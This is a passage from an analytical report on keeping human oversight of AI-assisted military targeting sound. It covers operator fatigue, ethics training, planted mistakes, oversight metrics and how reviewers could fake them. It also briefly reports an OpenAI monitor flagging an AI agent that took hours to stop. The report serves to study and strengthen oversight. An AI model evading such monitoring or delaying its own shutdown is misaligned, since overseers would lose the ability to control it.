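Heller says his argument depends on evidence, but much of that evidence does not exist. Bo notes that there are no good statistics on human targeting errors, which makes it hard to compare them with AI errors. Heller replies that psychologists have studied decision-making extensively and that armies know how accurately soldiers shoot. Neither kind of evidence gives a rate of wrongful attacks, since a soldier can hit the person he aimed at and still have chosen the wrong one.

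A fair test would give the same cases to rested crews, tired crews, crews with AI support, and machines alone. The cases would include funerals, surrendering soldiers and deliberate attempts to fool the machine, and the researchers would know the truth about each one. They would count missed threats as well as wrongful attacks, and report results separately for cities, open country and the sea. If a machine made no mistakes in 3,000 independent cases, they could be 95% confident that its error rate in similar cases was below about one in 1,000, but they would learn much less about situations that nobody had thought to include.

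Even a perfect test of individual decisions would not show how often armies would attack. Enemark warns that machines could reduce the harm in each incident but increase total violence. If a weapon halved the error rate but led an army to attack three times as often, wrongful attacks would rise by 50%. Only records from real wars, with independent investigations of who died, could show whether this happened.

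Heller thinks that if the machines passed all these tests, and a commander could fairly answer for every attack, it would be wrong to reject them because more civilians would die. Enemark would still see a loss, because people sometimes show mercy to an enemy they may lawfully kill, or disobey a rule that would lead to something terrible. Part of this objection is about outcomes, and researchers could test that part by counting the people soldiers spare, because a test that counted only unlawful killings would leave them out.

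The rest of the disagreement is moral. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) concluded that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some critics have claimed but still strong enough to support a ban. Heller thinks Sparrow would change his mind if machines proved better at obeying the law, so good enough evidence might end the dispute for some critics. *Programmed to Obey* (2025), a law article, takes no position on whether autonomous weapons can outperform people. Such evidence would not refute its argument, which applies either way.

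## What could keep operators' judgement sound, and how could anyone check?

Armies will keep asking people to approve strikes for some years, however capable machines become, so they need ways to keep those people fit to decide. Some remedies are cheap, and a few are supported by decent evidence, but almost none of that evidence comes from operators. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on how people oversee AI consists mostly of artificial checking tasks or theory. There is even less research on how people oversee weapons.

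### Rest, staffing and company

Shorter hours are the obvious remedy for exhausted crews, but they are expensive. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 3.4 people working 50 hours each or 4.2 working 40. Cutting the week from 50 hours to 40 therefore requires a quarter more people, before allowing for leave. If an air force officially shortens the week without hiring, crews will probably keep working the same hours but record fewer of them.

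Drone crews who work long hours report more distress, but nobody has randomly assigned squadrons to long or short working weeks and compared their decisions. The Norwegian experiment on sleep-deprived cadets is better evidence, and it suggests that guaranteed sleep before each shift might protect judgement more than a weekly cap on hours would.

Another option is to limit how long operators work without a break, since breaks help people recover. Airport X-ray screeners search images for rare threats, as some operators do, and the EU lets them do this for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how screeners' performance changes over time. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began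 to miss more threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate dropped by 2%, then fell faster as the shift went on.

Operators can't simply copy this rule, because screeners can judge each suitcase separately, while someone who has watched a house since dawn remembers that two children went in at nine. If she hands over every 20 minutes, a later operator may not know about the children. A crew could instead rotate the person who watches the screen and keep a second person who knows what happened earlier, but this again takes more people.

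A second person can also keep the first one alert. Devitt (2022), an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, describes how Uber cut the number of people in each of its self-driving test cars from two to one in 2017. The remaining operator had nobody to discuss hazards with, and seldom had to intervene because the cars had improved. The following year, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona, while the operator was on her phone. Devitt thinks Uber should have foreseen this, because psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching a screen miss more as time passes. But having other people present does not guarantee good judgement, as in Uruzgan, where the drone crew talked one another into seeing rifles.

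Operators can tell psychologists and chaplains who work inside a squadron and have the right security clearance what actually happened, which they can't tell their families. Distress among American crews fell after psychologists joined drone units, though not necessarily because of them. In the US military, what someone tells a chaplain is confidential, whereas a psychologist may have to inform a commander that an operator is unfit for duty. Operators may therefore speak more freely to the chaplain, who has less power to take them off the rota. If this support fails, it will probably be because a squadron uses both to keep people working when they need a month off.

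### Ninety minutes of ethics training

The best field evidence for any remedy comes from the brigade in Iraq that Warner and colleagues surveyed. Annual surveys in 2006 and 2007 had found the same level of mistreatment of civilians, so an American general ordered ethics training for everyone under his command. Officers and sergeants taught their own subordinates in small groups for 60 to 90 minutes, using a script and clips from war films. In one clip, from *Black Hawk Down*, soldiers have to work out whether a child is a fighter.

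The researchers compared 397 soldiers surveyed about four months before the training with 421 surveyed about three months after it:

| What soldiers reported | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged property when it was not necessary | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant when it was not necessary | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a member of their unit mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Met ethical situations in which they did not know what to do | 30.0% | 11.2% |
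| Would report a colleague for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a colleague for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

All of these changes were statistically significant except the fall in hitting and kicking. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the two surveys covered different soldiers.

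The paper's figures also suggest another explanation, which is that the fighting had eased. Soldiers in both surveys reported what combat they had experienced since arriving in Iraq. The second group had been there about three times as long, but nearly the same share had been through an attack or ambush (51%, against 50% of the first group) and had searched homes (27%, against 28%). Those shares should have risen if the fighting had continued at the same pace. Violence in Iraq did fall sharply over those months, and soldiers who fight less have fewer occasions to break down a door. The drop in fighting is a weaker explanation for soldiers' greater willingness to report colleagues. Some soldiers may have learned which answer their sergeant wanted, although the survey was anonymous and came months later.

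The evidence is good enough to justify a remedy that takes only 90 minutes per soldier. For drone crews, the session should cover a situation they might face, such as an analyst reporting a child and a more senior pilot insisting that it is an adolescent. The session's weakness is that it depends on the leader, because a commander who is impatient for strikes will teach impatience whatever the script contains.

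Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, recommend putting ethical problems, including some with no right answer, into demanding field exercises, because people may not reason under stress as they do in a classroom. They also point out that armies usually teach ethics and mental health separately, although each affects the other. The paper does not report a trial of this training, but a squadron could easily test it by having a child appear in the fifth hour of a simulated night shift.

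### Making people think before they approve

Designers often have software explain its recommendations to stop people deferring to it. But explanations can make people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong, according to a review of earlier research in *AI Watchdog* (2026). Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. If the software explains that a man is a target because he visited a known safe house, the officer still has to find out whether he went there and whether it was a safe house.

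A cognitive forcing function interrupts people before they can automatically accept a machine's recommendation, for example by making them record their own answer first or write down why the machine could be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which such designs reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. People tended to find the most effective designs frustrating and cumbersome.

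However, *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. The study's 373 participants had to judge the risk that psychiatric patients would be violent. This task is closer to an operator's than most, since an operator also has to predict what a stranger will do. Perhaps thinking harder does not help much when the file contains too little information to settle the question.

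For targeting, the most promising design still seems to be having the officer watch the video and record who is in the house before seeing the software's verdict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this order for people who check software for security flaws. A busy officer could defeat it by typing "two fighters" every time, and officers asked for reasons would soon just type "meets criteria". An independent check, like the second source that Holland Michel wants before an approval, is harder to fake. But the second source has to get its information separately, because two databases that copied the same old entry would agree even if it was wrong.

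Designers should also measure accuracy directly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display for people checking an AI agent's work. People using the display found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. An army might well buy such a display for its speed and take its officers' confidence as proof that it worked.

A cap on approvals per hour would deal with haste more bluntly. At six an hour, an officer has ten minutes for each target, and a long list must wait or go to more officers. There is little evidence on how such caps would work in targeting, but a commander could get around one by putting forty men into a single approval, or an officer could decide in 20 seconds and wait out the rest of the ten minutes. A cap would also need an exception for troops under fire, which would give crews a reason to describe more cases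 that way.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* has a sensible rule for decisions that even a competent reviewer would not have enough time to judge. People should set limits on the machine beforehand rather than send her each decision, because her approval would add nothing.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

The US Transportation Security Administration checks whether airport screeners are paying attention by projecting fictitious weapons onto their live X-ray images, as Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. American clinical laboratories must likewise process samples whose results are known but withheld from them, alongside those of real patients. Pistillo and his colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want AI companies to slip flawed proposals into the work that staff review and count how many the staff reject.

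An army could do the same with targets. Now and then, the software would propose one that the testers know is wrong, such as a clinic listed under its former military use. If the officer approved it, the system would cancel the strike and alert her to the error. She would get the quick, clear feedback that real strikes rarely provide. Seeing mistakes more often should also help her catch them, because people get worse at finding things that almost never appear.

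The method has several weaknesses:

- Planted cases can look artificial. Some of the weapons projected at airports do not fit in with the rest of the bag, and screeners find those more easily.
- People behave differently when they suspect a test, so, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, the results probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work.
- An officer may relax if she comes to believe that the system will cancel her mistakes.
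- A software fault could send a real missile to a planted target. Testers could avoid this by using a separate queue of old cases, but officers would then know that they were taking a test.

Catch rates based on only a few planted mistakes are also misleading. An officer who catches eight of ten might have a true catch rate of about 44% to 97%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* therefore recommends pooling results over time and using a large library of realistic items before judging any individual.

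Some of the planted mistakes should look sound on the screen, like the school in Minab, with the correction available in another system. Otherwise the test would measure how well an officer reads a file, but not whether anyone checks other sources.

### How much of the killing should operators see?

Devitt wants operators to be morally engaged, which she treats as a virtue between two failings, moral disengagement and moral injury. In her account, engaged operators feel responsible for what they decided, while those with a moral injury feel responsible for more than their share of a decision that many commanders, engineers and politicians also contributed to.

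This is a good aim, but moral injury is not always an exaggeration. Someone who killed a family by approving a strike without looking may feel exactly as guilty as she should. One person can also suffer from both numbness and moral injury, feeling nothing at work and then being unable to forgive herself ten years later. Lower distress therefore does not prove that an operator has moved closer to the middle.

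To protect operators, Devitt suggests borrowing a practice from social media companies, whose software can remove some of the worst images before human moderators see them. Software could assess the damage after a strike, limit how long or how graphic the footage is, or divide it among several people so that no one watches all of it. She leaves each state to decide how much its operators should witness.

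Hiding harm might, however, produce the numbness it is meant to prevent. An operator who sees only a building fall and a message that the target is destroyed has less reason to hesitate next time. In the ladybird experiment, people felt slightly better about killing when they did it over a video link. Footage of the aftermath is also one of the few ways operators learn that they were wrong. Someone would have to decide which images are disturbing enough to filter out, and the most disturbing, such as those of an injured child, are also the most important to see. Sharing the footage among ten people may leave none of them feeling responsible.

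Showing operators everything also has risks. Repeated gore can desensitise them, and watching bystanders die is linked to symptoms of PTSD. A reasonable compromise would limit repetition without withholding information. Nothing should filter what operators see before a strike. Afterwards, they should learn how many people died, who the dead were and whether the operators had judged them correctly. But operators should not have to keep watching wounded people unless it serves a purpose.

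Nobody has tested this compromise, but a test would not be hard to run. An air force could randomly assign crews to see full or limited footage of the aftermath, then compare how well they slept and how many bystanders they noticed in simulated strikes. If the crews with limited footage slept better and noticed just as many bystanders, the objection would be much weaker.

### Settling the moral questions beforehand

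In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for weapons that act too fast for anyone to think, or so rarely that nobody can stay alert. They are modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide.

A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, using simulated missions. They would slow down a fast system until they could follow each of its decisions, and speed up a slow one so that their minds did not wander. The finished document would set out the following, among other things:

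- what the weapon can do, and the terrain and weather in which it works;
- which missions it may carry out, and within what limits;
- the legal obligations that apply;
- the commander's goals, values and tolerance for risk;
- who is responsible for what, with the manufacturer answering for functions it designed and the commander for behaviour they authorised;
- what the weapon must record for a later review.

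Such a document could easily include the limits on time, place and target that Wood describes. The directive also names a person who had time to think and whom an investigator could question.

Devitt acknowledges that in medicine, where doctors and patients have used advance directives since the 1970s, much evidence shows that the documents fail to improve the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and few conversations about future care are detailed enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to a few planned functions, and that it won't change its mind.

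That constancy is dangerous if people move into the target area after launch. In a hospital, a doctor or relative can interpret the patient's wishes in light of new facts, but nobody can do this for a weapon that is out of contact. Directives are better suited to Devitt's less controversial examples, such as robots that search for trapped miners or a torpedo sent to disable a ship. The most likely failure is that a tired commander signs a copy of last month's directive. An expiry time of a few hours would force somebody to sign it again, though they might not reread it.

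van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, begin from the principle that people make all the moral decisions. A machine may carry out a moral decision that someone has already made, but may not make one. The researchers, from the Dutch institute TNO, describe several ways to divide the work. Applied to a surveillance drone, four of them look like this:

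| Division of work | Example | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| A person watches and takes over when a moral question arises | The drone flies itself until she sees civilians | Her attention wanders during hours in which nothing happens |
| A person decides beforehand | She forbids the drone to fly low over civilians | Something happens that she did not foresee |
| A person decides beforehand and can adjust the plan later | She sets the rule, then changes it during the flight | She has too little time or information to adjust it well |
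| The machine recognises a moral question and hands it over | The drone detects civilians and asks her what to do | She stops looking for whatever it has not detected |

Van Diggelen and colleagues favour settling as much as possible in advance while leaving people able to make late changes. That seems right, although work does not divide neatly into moral and technical parts. They acknowledge that sorting aircraft into friendly and hostile, which looks technical, may lead somebody further down the chain to open fire.

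They also tried out a team with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town while unarmed, dog-shaped robots helped them search for victims of an explosion. The soldiers felt less in control when they did not know what an unseen robot was doing. Several thought human control was important but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robots' actions. The trial was small and involved no weapons, so it can support only weak conclusions, and the researchers did not test whether anyone made better decisions. But the complaint about workload is a warning to designers, because soldiers will look for ways around a safeguard that slows them down.

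### What to measure, and how people would cheat

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but have little practical effect. To detect it, somebody has to measure what reviewers do. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. For strikes, that would mean counting the people whom operators wrongly killed, but armies often don't know that number, or learn it too late. An inspector would need signs that are visible sooner:

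| Measure | What it could reveal | How people could cheat | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Reviews too short for anyone to have read the file | Leave the file open and do something else | Record which evidence the officer opened |
| Refusal rate | Approval of everything | Refuse a few unimportant targets each week | Have a second team recheck a random sample of decisions |
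| Planted mistakes caught | Whether checking works | Use easy cases, or warn the officers | Have outsiders write the cases and change them often |
| Hours on duty and rest between shifts | Exhaustion | Work unrecorded hours, or move the overtime to another job | Compare the rota with computer log-ins |
| Time taken to stop a strike in a drill | Whether the power to abort is real | Announce the drill in advance | Hold drills without notice, including at night |

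The refusal rate needs the most careful interpretation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing its work. That is reasonable if the error rate is high and she has seen enough cases. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that 50 targets in a row are all correct is about one in 200. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the chance is about 60%, so approving all 50 is very weak evidence that she isn't reviewing them.

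A refusal rate that looks healthy is even weaker evidence of sound judgement. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and an officer refuses 100 at random to satisfy her inspectors. Her refusal rate matches the software's error rate, but on average she catches only ten of the mistakes and approves the other 90. Of the 900 targets she approves, 10% are therefore wrong, the same share as before her review. Inspectors could discover this only through the planted mistakes or a second review.

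Stopping a system can also take longer than noticing a problem with it. In an incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitoring system at the AI company OpenAI flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A missile operator may have less than a minute to act, so a drill should measure the time from the operator's first doubt to the moment the weapon turns away.

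Interviews could help explain why an operator approved a strike, which numbers will not show. Devitt has drafted questions to ask afterwards, such as at which points the operator felt responsible, free to apply her own considerations, and capable of making the decision. If ten officers all say they stopped feeling responsible when the software displayed its score, the designers have something to fix. But officers who think their answers could end up in a disciplinary file will soon learn to say they felt responsible throughout.

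The squadron's own commander should not run these checks, because he would be assessing his own work. An inspector from outside his chain of command could run them, provided she can see classified files and publish at least the totals. No state has agreed to such inspections at the UN, and the draft text there does not mention fatigue.

### Why not screen operators for emotion?

An air force could try to measure operators' emotions directly. It could have them wear heart-rate monitors, use cameras to read their faces, or ask them every month whether they feel numb.

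A test for numbness would wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 operators are numb, and that a test detects 80% of them but also flags 10% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 64 people and wrongly flag 92, so most of the people it flagged would not be numb. The test also would not show who decides badly, so using it to choose who keeps the job could mean losing a numb operator who notices every child and keeping a warm-hearted one who trusts the software completely.

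Screening would also invade people's private lives. To distinguish numbness from desensitisation to strikes, screeners would have to ask an operator how she feels about her husband and children. Few people want an employer to have that information, particularly one that decides their promotion and security clearance.

It would also discourage honest reporting. Soldiers already disclose less when a questionnaire records their names, and the most distressed pilots would have the most reason to learn the right answers. The air force would then know less about its crews than before it started asking, even though their scores were excellent.

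A military would do better to keep questions about emotion anonymous and report the answers only for groups large enough that no individual can be identified. Tests recorded under an operator's name should cover judgement at work, such as how many planted mistakes the operator catches at four in the morning. Operators should also be able to hand over a decision without giving a reason or having it recorded against them. Some people would use this to avoid unpleasant work, and a squadron would need a spare officer on each shift. But a distressed officer could pass the case to a colleague while there was still time to decide it.
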